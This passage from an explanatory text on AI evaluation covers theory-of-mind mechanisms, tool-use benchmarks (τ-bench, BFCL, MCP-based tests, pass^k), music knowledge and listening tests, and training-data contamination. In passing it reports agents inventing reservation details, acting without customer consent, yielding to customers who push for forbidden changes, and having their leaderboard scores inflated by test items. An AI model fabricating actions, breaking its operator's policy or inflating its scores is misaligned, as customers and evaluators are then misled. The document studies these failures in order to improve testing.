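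A mostly separate group of heads, later in the model, retrieves the answer. When Sahin and colleagues changed the mismatch signal, these heads switched their attention between the old location and the new one, so the signal seems to work as a pointer to the part of the story that contains the answer. This is a reasonable way to solve the task, and it is clearly more than a memory of the Sally–Anne story. The evidence comes from three story templates and one code template, mostly in a single model, with some of the analyses repeated in Google's Gemma-2-27B, and it doesn't rule out additional mechanisms that deal only with beliefs.

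### What passing shows

Evidence from people suggests a more specialised ability. Sahin and colleagues cite brain-imaging studies in which the right temporoparietal junction responds considerably more to stories about false beliefs than to matched stories about false photographs. One could therefore argue that a model which treats Sam's belief like an outdated list doesn't have a theory of mind. The false-belief test would then be measuring a general skill despite being presented as a social test, like the George Washington University test of social intelligence.

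Alternatively, a general mechanism could be one way of having the ability. A false belief is a representation that no longer matches the world, and to predict what Sam will do, one has to notice the mismatch and answer according to what she believes. People also rely on memory and language when they reason about others, and we still credit them with the ability.

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" a theory of mind: giving the answers that people give, or reaching them by the same computation. Most positive findings are about answers, while critics usually design their altered stories to expose a difference in computation, so both sides can be right. Hu and colleagues prefer to ask about the computation, and they give the example of a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass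 the mirror test, in which an animal or child shows self-recognition by touching a mark on its own face, but it would not recognise itself.

Kosinski argued that either models that pass the tests have a theory of mind, or psychologists need to rethink the tests they use on children. Ullman rejects this choice. He argues that a test can be valid for children but not for models, because it adds to the great deal we already know about how children work and learn. Similarly, ignoring "have a nice day" is rude when a person says it, but not when it's a recording. This is the problem of measurement invariance again, and Ullman's answer seems right. It also means that we can't tell from passing alone whether a model has a theory of mind, however many stories it gets right.

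Kosinski is more inclined to judge by behaviour. He asks us to imagine replacing each neuron in a person's brain with a tiny room in which an operator follows instructions, so that the brain behaves exactly as before. He thinks this replica would still understand language and other minds, even though no single operator does. If so, a language model's being made of simple parts doesn't rule out its having such understanding. But a perfect replica would match the person in every situation, while the models in these experiments matched people on some stories and not on others. The thought experiment doesn't establish how much matching is enough, and Kosinski leaves that to the reader.

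The second reading of the mechanism is more useful for predicting what a model will do, as long as the claim stays narrow. A general detector of outdated information is a good basis for answering questions about people who missed something, such as parents who haven't read a message, but it gives much less reason to expect that the model will notice what a person can see through a transparent bag, or whether a friend meant to be rude about the curtains. Because these abilities share the name "theory of mind", people are inclined to assume that they occur together, as they tend to in adults. Researchers could test this in an open-weight model by switching off the shared heads and checking whether the model also gets worse at understanding hints and faux pas. If it doesn't, its false-belief score is poor evidence of how well it understands either.

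## Simulated environments for tool use

A model can correctly infer that a parent has missed a message and still move the wrong lesson in the booking system. In tool use, the model responds with a series of actions, each of which changes the information it receives next. Testers therefore build small simulated workplaces with a database, a set of tools and often a simulated customer.

### How a tool call works

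A language model produces only text, so it cannot open a database itself. Before the conversation starts, the surrounding software adds each tool's name, purpose and arguments to the prompt. To use a tool, the model writes a call in a fixed format, such as `get_reservation_details(reservation_id="FQ8APE")`. The software runs the function and adds the result to the text, and the model then writes another call or a message to the user. People call a model working in this loop an *agent*.

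Developers once had to write a separate connection between each application and each tool. In November 2024 Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard for these connections. *Network and Systems Performance Characterization of MCP-Enabled LLM Agents* (2025) describes its three parts. The *host* is the application that shows the model the available tools and interprets its output. The *client* passes each call to the *server*, which makes the tool available and returns the result. Testers can use MCP to connect many models to the same real services.

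### One booking change, from request to database

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. The airline simulation has 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and 13 tools. The agent receives a policy document. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

OpenRouter, a company that routes requests to many providers' models, describes one task from a later version on its *τ²-Bench* page. A customer wants three changes to reservation FQ8APE: three more checked bags, a new passenger called Omar Rossi, and an upgrade from basic economy to economy. They want to pay with a gift card.

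The agent looks up the customer, finds the right reservation among several and checks each request against the policy. Customers may replace a passenger but not change the number of passengers. They may add bags but not remove them, and they may upgrade a basic economy ticket but not move it to another flight. A regular member gets one free bag in economy and none in basic economy, so a member with no bags yet who upgrades and adds three pays for two instead of three, at $50 each. The booking tool doesn't check this, so the agent has to enter the right number of paid bags.

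The policy requires the agent to list the changes and get an explicit yes before altering anything. The agent then makes three tool calls, one each for the cabin, the passenger and the bags. When the conversation ends, the test program carries out the reference solution on a fresh copy of the database and compares that copy with the agent's database by their hashes, short codes computed from their contents. GPT-5.1 made all three changes correctly, the hashes matched, and it passed.

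Read literally, the policy bans flight changes only for basic economy tickets, so an agent could upgrade the ticket first and then change the flight. If the customer had wanted a different flight, the reference solution might have been a refusal, and an agent that found this legitimate route would then have been marked wrong.

### Three ways of scoring

The simplest method is to compare the model's call with an expected one. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) made this the basis of the best-known early test of tool use. Its checker examines the structure of a call instead of running every tool, so the test can cover thousands of functions. This works well when a request has one right call. In the Omar Rossi task, however, the agent can change the passenger before or after the cabin, and a checker that required one fixed order would fail a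 good run. A checker that tests only the format can also accept a bad call. In one of OpenRouter's runs, Llama 3.1 8B began with a correctly formatted call to change a reservation for a passenger called "John Doe", but the reservation was invented and every detail in the call was false.

τ-bench instead checks the final state. The reward for a task is

r = r_action × r_output

where r_action is 1 if the final database matches the reference, r_output is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the required information, and each is otherwise 0. The agent can take any route to the right result. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can still pass after breaking the rules, for example by returning an order without the customer's consent.

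An agent can also pass some tasks by doing nothing. *Veritas* (2026), a project on building better checkers, found that the reference solution never changes the database in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. An agent that transferred every customer to a human could pass these tasks, except any that require it to state some fact. *Veritas* also altered the reference actions to produce slightly wrong solutions, and on one group of tasks the official check caught only 53% of them on average. The check can be too strict as well. One task requires the text "23553", so an agent that reports savings of "$23,552.50" fails.

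The remaining method is to have a person or another language model judge the whole transcript. *MCP-AgentBench* (2025) uses a model as the judge for 600 requests involving 188 tools. A judge who reads everything can notice that the agent never asked for consent. But *MCP-Universe* (2025) argues that model judges favour certain styles and are unsuitable for tasks that depend on current information. For instance, a judge relying on an outdated share price might reject the correct one.

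| Method | What it can wrongly pass | What it can wrongly fail |
|---|---|---|
| Match the expected call | Invented details in the right format, if the checker looks only at format | A different route to the same result |
| Check the final state | A change made without consent, or inaction on a refusal task | A valid solution or wording that the reference did not anticipate |
| Judge the transcript | A convincing report of a change that never happened | Correct information that the judge does not have |

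For a booking system, the final state is the best place to start grading, because it records what the customer will get. Reading a sample of transcripts can then reveal where the agent acted without the customer's consent or broke a rule.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

In 2024 the best model on τ-bench was GPT-4o, which completed 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy document, its shop score fell only to 56.8%, so most of its successes there needed little more than common sense. Its airline score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The airline score was therefore much better evidence that the model could follow unfamiliar rules.

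The second version, τ²-bench, came out in June 2025 and added a telecom domain in which the customer can also use tools, as in a technical support call. This domain is now saturated. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* table lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% and GPT-5.4 at 98.9%.

On the airline tasks, GPT-5.1 led OpenRouter's November 2026 table with 80.0%. GPT-6 Astra Pro, a much newer model, scored 72.7%, according to a copy of the table on Shopot. The gap is weak evidence that the older model is better at using tools. OpenRouter runs the test mainly to compare the companies that serve the models, and it warns about several faults in the scoring. Near the top of the table, those faults and random variation could easily affect scores more than differences in ability do.

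The third version is much harder. Sierra, the company behind the series, announced *𝜏³-Bench* in March 2026 with a new banking domain. The agent has to search 698 company documents, which often mention tools missing from its original list. The best model at launch, GPT-5.2, succeeded on about 25% of the tasks, and supplying the exact documents needed raised the best result only to 40%. The difficulty therefore lay in both finding the rules and working out how to apply them. ZenML reports that GPT-5.5 had reached 37.4% by May.

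Models of roughly the same generation scored almost 100% on telecom support and well below half on banking support. Both tasks are customer service with tools and come from the same series of tests, so neither score measures how good a model is at tool use in general.

Sierra also tested spoken conversations. Text models that reason before answering completed about 85% of the tasks, and text models without reasoning completed about 54%. Voice agents completed 31–51% with clear audio and 26–38% with background noise, interruptions and poor connections. The tasks, tools and grading were identical for voice and text, so they cannot explain the gap. Often an agent misheard a name or an email address and never got past the identity check.

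BFCL has also changed, and version 4 gives 40% of the weight to agentic tasks, such as web search and memory, and 30% to multi-turn conversations, according to LLM Reference's *BFCL* page. The 56 model variants listed in October 2026 scored from 7.2% to 77.5%. Small differences in score mean little because the entries do not always record the software used around the model.

MCP has made it easier to test models on real services. MCP-Universe uses 11 real servers and checks whether the agent completed the task. *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) reports success rates on it of 44.16% for GPT-5 and 33.33% for Grok-4. Scores on later tests are higher. Agentpedia lists Claude Fable 5 at 83.3% on *MCP-Atlas* (2026), which also uses real servers, and at 61.7% on Toolathlon, a set of 108 tasks across 32 applications. Because these tests use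 different tasks, the scores don't show how much models improved between 2025 and 2026.

Tasks can be unrealistic even when a test uses real servers. *OSWorld-MCP* (2025) criticises MCP-Bench, another of these tests, because its tasks were written to fit the available tools. Real customers ask for what they need, whether or not a suitable tool exists.

### When every attempt has to succeed

Yao and colleagues also wanted to know whether an agent would handle the same request correctly every time. They defined *pass^k* as the chance that k separate attempts at a task all succeed, averaged over the tasks. If c of n attempts at a task succeed, the estimate for that task is

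C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. With eight successes in ten attempts, pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%.

Agents with the same average success rate can have different pass^8 scores. Consider three agents that each average 90%. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or 43%. The second always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80% of the time on the others, so its pass^8 is (1 + 0.8⁸)/2, or 58%. The third always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and never on the tenth, so its pass^8 is 90%.

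An average of 90% can therefore describe very different agents. A manager could assign the tasks the third agent can't do to a member of staff and leave the rest to the agent. The first agent could fail at any task, even one it handled perfectly the day before. To distinguish such agents, testers should report pass^k alongside the average or, better still, the success rate on each task.

The pass^k metric measures how repeatable an agent's success is on a single request, not the chance that it will satisfy the next k customers. If each of the next eight customers brings a request drawn at random from the same mix of tasks, the chance that all eight will be satisfied is 0.9⁸, or 43%, for all three agents.

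Real agents are usually somewhere between the first agent and the third. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the shop tasks was just under 25%. If it had been equally likely to succeed on every task, its average of about 61% would have given a pass^8 of only 2%. GPT-5.5's pass^4 on the banking tasks was 20.6%, and the same assumption would again have given about 2%. Both models almost always completed some tasks and almost never completed others.

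The choice of measure can also change a ranking. On the *Dev Set Leaderboard* of CAR-bench, a test of in-car assistants, GPT-5.2 is slightly ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 on average (68% to 67%), but Claude leads on pass^3 (58% to 53%).

### Tools from several domains at once

Most of these tests give the agent only the tools that belong to the task. An airline test provides airline tools, so the agent can infer a good deal about the work to expect. Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) removed this clue in *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*.

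General AgentBench, a test by Li and colleagues, has 496 tasks from seven existing benchmarks, covering web search, coding, reasoning over long documents and tool use. Each benchmark becomes an MCP server, and one host presents all the tools to the agent as a single collection. The agent has to work out what sort of task it has and which tools are relevant. Tools from other domains still work, so an agent with a search question can run code that doesn't help answer it. Li and colleagues tested ten models three times in this setting and three times in the usual one, where the agent has tools for only a single domain.

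| Model | Single domain | All tools at once | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 60.9 | 47.1 | −22.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.4 | 45.0 | −7.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.7 | 39.1 | −16.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.4 | 32.4 | −27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3 | 30.5 | −31.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.5 | 30.9 | −25.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9 | 37.0 | −9.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 36.6 | 26.1 | −28.7% |
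| Qwen3-Next | 36.4 | 32.6 | −10.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32.9 | 29.7 | −9.8% |

All ten models did worse, most by roughly 10% to 30% in relative terms. GPT-5's score fell by 22.7%, or about 14 percentage points, and its lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 shrank from 12.5 points to about two.

Results for individual models and tasks differ much more than the averages do. On the tasks from τ²-bench, GPT-5 fell from 60% to 32%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 49% to 48%. On mathematical questions about long documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 61.3% to 24.0%, while GPT-5 stayed at 64.0%. Because the drop depends on both the model and the task, no standard adjustment can convert a single-domain score into a score with many tools.

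Extra tools sometimes helped. With them, Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on BrowseComp, a test of difficult web searches, rose from 16.2% to 23.1%. In one search task about an AI model, an agent with only web search found little after six turns, while an agent with the full collection found a tool for searching Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and got the details directly.

The comparison does not show why most scores fell. An agent with more tools can choose the wrong one, but it also has to read a longer prompt and a policy that covers every domain. Testers could partly separate these explanations by lengthening the prompt by the same amount with irrelevant text instead of tools. The models date from 2025, and newer models' scores may fall less.

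Still, the experiment shows that a score with one set of tools can be a poor guide to performance with a larger set, even when the tasks are the same. If the music school also gave its assistant access to email, accounts and web search, the school should rerun its 40 booking requests with all the tools connected.

### What else changes the score

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out how unfamiliar environments behave by acting in them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's scores with two different software setups. With the standard software, which carries forward only the notes that the model saves, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%. With software that also preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, it scored 99.9%. The lower score can be compared with those of other models tested under the same conditions, while the higher one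 is better evidence of what the model can do when the software preserves its earlier work.

Even small faults in a simulated environment can change a model's score. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes repairs that the AI company Z.ai made to Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of work at a computer's command line. One missing software package had been crashing the agent. According to Z.ai, repairs to the environment alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. An agent's own software can also inflate its score. In December 2025 the maintainers of the *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard removed one agent's results because its built-in examples included items from the test.

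Such differences make old and new scores hard to compare. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 30.0% on the original airline tasks with a general-purpose scaffold. GPT-5.1 later scored 80.0%, but on a different version of the test with different software, so most of the 50-point gap may have nothing to do with the model.

The model that plays the simulated customer can make mistakes too. OpenRouter has seen it end a conversation before the agent had finished, reveal its hidden instructions, and keep a stuck agent talking until the run reached its limit of 200 steps. Using a different model as the customer shifts every agent's score.

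A simulated customer can also be too easy to deal with. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked at 13 airline tasks in which the customer pushes for something the policy forbids. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. That difference would matter to an airline whose customers often argue. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) simulates emotional customers. Its reviewers had to correct 101 of its 580 tasks before using them.

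Kirgis and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in 25 of the 50 original airline tasks. Some reference solutions broke the airline's policy, and some customers had unclear instructions. Removing those 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%, which implies an average of about 1.6% on the faulty tasks.

The corrected score may be slightly too high, because Kirgis and colleagues looked for faults partly among the tasks that nearly every agent failed. But they checked each suspected fault by hand, and their audit is convincing evidence that the original scores were far too low. Sierra has since corrected many of the tasks.

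Repairing a test can also change its difficulty. When an instruction doesn't match its checker, the tester can rewrite the instruction to fit the checker or make the checker accept any correct solution. *Benchmarks as Software* recommends changing the checker, because a more explicit instruction may reveal part of the answer.

Some developers report *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It is easy to confuse with *pass^k*, but more attempts raise pass@k and lower pass^k. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports results on SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code. The model solved 88.0% of the tasks on one attempt and 99.2% within four attempts.

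A success rate that counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds is useful if somebody can reliably recognise the successful attempt. In General AgentBench, allowing four attempts instead of one raised the share of tasks with at least one correct solution by about half, but Li and colleagues found that the models often failed to pick out the correct one. Choosing the best of four attempts also doesn't help an airline if the first has already cancelled the customer's flight.

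## Tests of musical knowledge and listening

The music school called its 60 questions a test of written music knowledge because calling them a test of "music" would have overstated what they covered. Music examiners avoid the same problem by giving pupils separate marks for prepared pieces, sight-reading and listening. A language model might know who wrote *La mer*, work out a chord from its notes, read a printed score, compose a waltz to order or recognise a waltz in a recording. Researchers have found models that are excellent at one of these tasks and barely better than guessing at another.

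### Music as text and as sound

A text-only model has to read music as notation. Many testers use ABC, a plain-text format common in folk-music archives, and *Do Language Models Need Music Supervision?* (2026) explains its main rules. Capital letters stand for the notes of the octave that starts at middle C, and lowercase letters stand for the notes an octave higher. A number after a letter multiplies the note's length, and a vertical line separates bars.

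In a 4/4 tune whose unit of length is the eighth-note, each bar has to last eight units. The bar "C2 E2 G2 c2" is complete, because 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8, while "C2 E2 G2 c" adds up to seven and is one eighth-note short. A program can check this with music21, a software library that converts ABC into pitches and durations, if it makes an exception for tunes that deliberately begin with a short bar. The program can't check whether the melody is good, and a piece that only repeated the complete bar, which climbs the notes of a C major chord, would pass.

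Notation also comes as MusicXML, a more detailed format for exchanging scores between programs, or as an image of the printed page. To handle recordings, a model needs an audio encoder, which converts sound into units that the language model can process alongside words. In *ChatMusician*, Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2024) compared formats on 1,000 songs, which averaged 288 units each in ABC and about 12,600 in one audio encoding. ABC also specifies every pitch and duration explicitly, while a model given a recording has to work them out from the sound.

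### Facts and theory

*The Music Maestro or The Musically Challenged* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduces ZIQI-Eval, which has 14,244 multiple-choice questions compiled from reference works, monographs and past exam papers with help from GPT-4. GPT-4 got 63% of them right. In one question, the model must pick the milestone work of Impressionist orchestral music from four pieces by Debussy. The answer key gives *Prelude to the Afternoon of a Faun*, but a musician could make a good case for *La mer*, another of the options. Another 200 questions form a "music generation test", in which the model reads the first half of a tune and picks the continuation from four options. GPT-4 scored 53.5%, but choosing a continuation is much easier than writing one, so the score is not evidence of how well it composes.

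MusicTheoryBench, which Yuan and colleagues introduced with ChatMusician, separates knowledge from reasoning. A college music teacher wrote its 372 questions, of which 269 test knowledge, 98 test reasoning and five serve as worked examples. GPT-4 scored 58.2% on knowledge but only 25.6% on reasoning, where guessing gives 25%. Worked examples and an instruction to play the role of a musician raised GPT-4's reasoning score to 39.5%. Yuan and colleagues report that their own model, ChatMusician, beat GPT-4 on reasoning by 26.3% to 25.6%, a difference of less than one question out of 98.

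Newer models have mostly closed this gap, at least on questions with clear rules. *Towards an AI Musician* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses programs to generate questions about rhythm, chords, intervals and scales from existing tunes. For one type of question, the program deletes the bar lines from a tune, keeps the original as the right answer and generates wrong placements as the other options. GPT-5 answered 97% of the 1,600 questions correctly in ABC notation. DeepSeek-V3 scored 75%, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model derived from it, scored 94%.

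The programs also turned the notation into images of printed music. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 96% with ABC but 55% with the images, so most of its mistakes on the images probably came from misreading the notation rather than from errors in music theory.

Wang and colleagues trained some models on 8,000 more questions of the same types, which allows a rough check of Gulliksen's rule that coaching should improve schoolwork along with the test score. The base version of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, rose from 23% to 71% on the generated questions and from 29% to 50% on MusicTheoryBench. It then scored 13 points higher than the standard reasoning version of the same model on the generated questions, but less than four points higher on MusicTheoryBench. It learned some music theory that carried over, but much of its advantage was specific to the generated questions.

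Even deliberately awkward theory questions no longer separate the leading models. The LessWrong post *testing llms on undergraduate music theory* contains 12 chord-spelling problems that took a week to devise, one of which requires a triple sharp. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0% without reasoning, its successor Sonnet 5 scored 91%, and GPT-5.6 Sol got everything right. Gemini 2.5 Pro also beat the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with only 12 questions, each worth about eight points, that may well be due to chance.

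### Answering without the recording

Tests that ask a model questions about recordings must also be run with the recording removed or replaced with noise. How far the score falls indicates how much the model relies on the audio, which a high score alone does not show.

*MuChoMusic* (Weck, Manco and colleagues, 2024) is one of the first large listening tests. The researchers had a language model turn written descriptions of 644 tracks into multiple-choice questions. Then 222 people listened to the tracks and checked the questions, after which 1,187 questions remained. The best of the five models tested, Qwen-Audio, scored 51.4%. As a control, the researchers replaced the correct track with noise or an unrelated track, and only two of the five models did significantly worse.

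Zang, O'Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Are you really listening?*, then gave the questions to 11 models that could not process sound. Many refused to answer until the prompt required a guess. Eight scored over 50%, and the best reached 56.4%, higher than Qwen-Audio scored with the music. One question asks which instrument begins the piece and offers a synthesizer, a "rueful tune", an acoustic guitar and vocals. Llama 3.1 70B ruled out the rueful tune because it isn't an instrument and correctly chose the acoustic guitar, reasoning that acoustic guitars often open songs.

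To remove such clues, Zang and colleagues kept the questions and right answers but replaced the wrong options. A language model proposed many candidates, and they kept those that a small text-only model found most tempting. They measured this with a "perceptual index":

PI = probability on the wrong options / probability on all the options

The average index rose from 0.43 to 0.86. A model that spread its guesses evenly over four options would have an index of 0.75, so the new options drew the text-only model away from the right answer. Text-only models fell to roughly chance, as did the listening models when they heard noise. The method can't repair bad questions, such as the two originals whose right answer is "Not specified in the description", although the model never sees a description. Adding tempting options also risks creating a second right answer, since an answer that sounds plausible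 for a recording is sometimes true of it.

Questions written carefully by experts can also contain clues that let a model answer without listening. For *HumMusQA*, Weck, Puentes and colleagues (2026) had three music theorists write 320 questions and answer one another's without seeing the key. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 64.3% with the music and 46.2% with noise. On the questions that need formal musical training, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 50.5% with the music and 50.0% from the text alone. One question asks for the name of a "very popular type of synthesizer sound". The answer is "supersaw", and the other options are basic waveforms, so the wording is enough to identify it. The theorists' review could establish that a listener would find one right answer, but it didn't test whether the questions could be answered without listening.

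Noise is a flawed control because a model may behave strangely when its input is so unlike its training data. *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) therefore uses an unrelated recording from the same collection. Looking separately at the questions a model gets wrong from the text alone is also informative. In *Don't CLAP* (2026), Qwen2-Audio chose between two captions for a recording and was right 64% of the time from the captions alone and 68% with the sound. When the captions differed over which instrument had the lead and the model's text-only choice was wrong, adding the sound mostly reinforced that choice. The model then picked the right caption only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

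### The same piano passage, read and heard

*PianoBench* (Bradshaw, Bukey and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of reading music with hearing it. Its 250 questions are about short passages from online piano lessons. Language models wrote the questions from the teachers' spoken remarks, and a researcher with musical training listened to the passages and selected which questions to use. Each model is tested in up to three conditions: with no music, with the notes listed as text, and, if it can process sound, with the piano recording.

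| Model | No music | Notes as text | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.8% | 93.2% | not tested |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63.6% | 89.2% | 80.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.0% | 88.8% | 64.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 48.8% | 86.8% | 55.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus | 52.0% | 57.2% | 63.2% |

The scores in the first column are far above the 25% expected from guessing, even though Bradshaw and colleagues used wrong options that had misled Gemma 4 12B, a smaller model. Such options may not mislead a stronger model, so testers need to repeat the no-music control with every new model.

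We can estimate how much the music helped by asking what share of the remaining questions it enabled a model to answer:

(score with music − score without) / (100 − score without)

This is 46% with the recording and 70% with the notes for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 5% and 71% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash's 5% comes from a gain of only five questions, which could be chance, so a reader who saw only its 64% score on recordings would badly overestimate its hearing. Qwen 3.5 Omni Plus gained more from the recording than from the notes. Reading music and hearing it are therefore separate abilities in these models, so a score for one is a poor guide to the other.

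A developer could partly make up for a model's weakness at listening by adding transcription software. PianoBench's lists of notes came from running such software on the same recordings, so GPT-6 Astra and the transcriber together could answer most questions about the passages without Astra processing the audio. But the researcher favoured clips with clear sound and reliable transcriptions, and a pupil's phone recording of an out-of-tune piano would be harder. Of Astra's 17 mistakes, four involved faulty transcriptions and one a wrong answer key. The others tended to concern broader features of passages with many notes, such as a waltz-like accompaniment.

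### Judging a composition

Suppose a teacher asks a model for a cheerful 16-bar waltz in G for a beginner who can play only five neighbouring notes. A program can check the length, metre, key and range, but a person has to decide whether the waltz is cheerful or worth practising.

A model that composes music must first produce valid notation. On 500 composing prompts, a program could read 94.6% of GPT-4's outputs in ABC notation and 99.6% of ChatMusician's. Yuan and colleagues also counted repeat signs as evidence of structure, and found them in 76% of ChatMusician's pieces and 70% of GPT-4's. This is a weak measure, because music with no coherent structure can still contain repeat signs.

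When listeners chose the more musical of two excerpts, they preferred ChatMusician to GPT-4 in 76% of comparisons. Yet neither model did meaningfully better than guessing on the reasoning questions in MusicTheoryBench. A fluent composition is therefore weak evidence that a model can analyse music.

Listener ratings depend on who is listening and what they hear. In *MusiChat* (2026), three groups with different amounts of musical experience each rated a different version of the melodies the most natural. *Beyond File-Level Splits* (2026) describes a more careful study, in which 80 listeners, split evenly between two musical backgrounds, gave 4,800 sets of ratings without knowing where the excerpts came from. The listeners said they couldn't judge the harmony in about 13% of cases, compared with 0.5% for rhythm. The excerpts lasted eight seconds, which is long enough to notice a clumsy rhythm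 but far too short to judge how a piece develops.

Experts can judge finer points, but studies usually include few experts. In *Verifier-Guided Twelve-Tone Composition* (2026), five composers and theorists compared pairs of pieces written for eight tasks. This gave 40 judgements for each pair of methods. The researchers grouped these judgements by task when calculating uncertainty.

Automatic measures cost less than human ratings but need to be checked against them. *MusicWeaver* (2025) did this with 20 people who had experience in music production or research. Fréchet Audio Distance, a common measure of how closely generated recordings resemble real ones, had a correlation of 0.56 with ratings of quality but only 0.39 with ratings of structure. A new measure designed for structure reached 0.72. Such measures can help a developer discard weak versions, but they don't replace listeners. *When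 Noise Lowers The Loss* (2026) notes that music evaluation still relies mainly on human ratings and that there is no established method for using language models as judges.

### Whose music the tests cover

HumMusQA takes its topics partly from two British sources, the syllabuses of the Associated Board of the Royal Schools of Music and the school music curriculum for 16-year-olds. These suit a British music school but are a narrow basis for claims about music in general. *Exploring LLMs for South Asian Music Understanding and Generation* (2026) finds that the main notation tests concentrate on Western tonal music and don't test whether models can follow a raga or a tala. A raga governs how a melody moves as well as which notes it uses, so a program that checked only the notes could approve a melody that trained listeners would reject.

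On ZIQI-Eval, nine of the 16 models, including GPT-4, did worse on questions about European traditional music than on questions about other regions. The average score was still higher for European music (43.5 against 36.5) because a minority of models did much better on it. Li and colleagues consider regional bias the most severe bias they found, but some of the gap may reflect differences in how hard the questions were.

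### Choosing a test for a particular use

Hearing involves several abilities, which *RAIL* (2026) divides up using the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest for judging rhythm, at 62.5%, while the much smaller Audio Flamingo 3 scored highest for musical judgement, at 74.5%. But Audio Flamingo 3 came last on PianoBench's recordings, with 37.2%, so its ranking as a musical listener depends on the test.

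A music school that wants a model to work with its own repertoire can avoid much of this uncertainty by testing the model on that repertoire. *Music I Care About* (Sourada, Vendrame and Hajič, 2026) provides software that generates questions from MusicXML scores, such as what the fourth soprano note is or how many perfect fourths the tenor line contains. It asks the same questions with the music presented as ABC notation, as an image of the score and, if the user has one, as a recording. On a set of chorales, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 59% of questions correctly across all three formats, and seven other systems scored between 39% and 46%. Guessing would score 20%. Sourada and colleagues estimate that 300 questions are enough to reliably detect a six-point difference between models, while 15 questions can detect only a 30-point difference.

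The software takes its answers from the score, so its questions can cover only what the composer wrote. To test whether a model can detect when a pupil rushes the difficult bars, a school would need recordings of pupils, with a teacher's comments as the answer key.

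## Do scores hold on new and reworded questions?

A school that generates questions from its own musical scores can be fairly sure that they weren't in any model's training data. This is rarely true of published tests, many of which have been online for years in the same places where developers collect training text. A model may therefore reproduce a memorised answer instead of working it out. Testers can check for this by changing the questions while testing the same skill. Scores often fall when they do, but memorisation is only one possible reason.

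### How questions leak, and how to tell

A developer's web crawler may collect the test file containing the question about the interval between C and the G above it, along with the answer. It may also collect a translation of the question, a reworded copy on a quiz site, or a forum thread in which students argue about the answer. A filter that deletes exact copies of test questions will catch only the test file. Developers also train models on exercises that resemble a test, sometimes to raise the score and sometimes because exam-style questions are convenient training material.

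The most direct check is to search the training data, but the leading developers don't publish theirs. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tried three indirect methods on questions from MMLU, the exam-style test in 57 subjects. They tested six models, all now old, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1.

They first searched the web for 513 questions, nine per subject. They flagged a question if the top five results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences, which was true of 13.8% of the questions. A page on the web is not necessarily in a model's training data, and the method misses reworded copies. The rates for single subjects are also very imprecise. Philosophy has the highest rate at 67%, or six questions out of nine, with a 95% interval from about 35% to 88%.

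Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate that contamination added about four percentage points to MMLU scores. They calculated this figure by multiplying the models' accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4, rather than measuring the effect directly. Comparing accuracy on flagged and unflagged questions would have been more informative, although questions that appear widely on the web may also be easier.

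For the second method, GPT-4o paraphrased 100 other MMLU questions and also wrote indirect versions, which described the subject of the question instead of naming it. Average accuracy was 61.5% on the originals, 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the indirect versions. Reddy M and Karmakar attribute the fall to reliance on familiar wording. But an indirect version can be harder for anyone, because a question that calls Beethoven "the composer of the *Eroica*" requires one more fact. GPT-4o also did nine points better on the paraphrases, which it had written itself, than on the originals. The size of the fall is uncertain. The breakdown by subject gives an average of 66.0% for the originals, which would make the loss on the indirect versions 11.5 points instead of seven.

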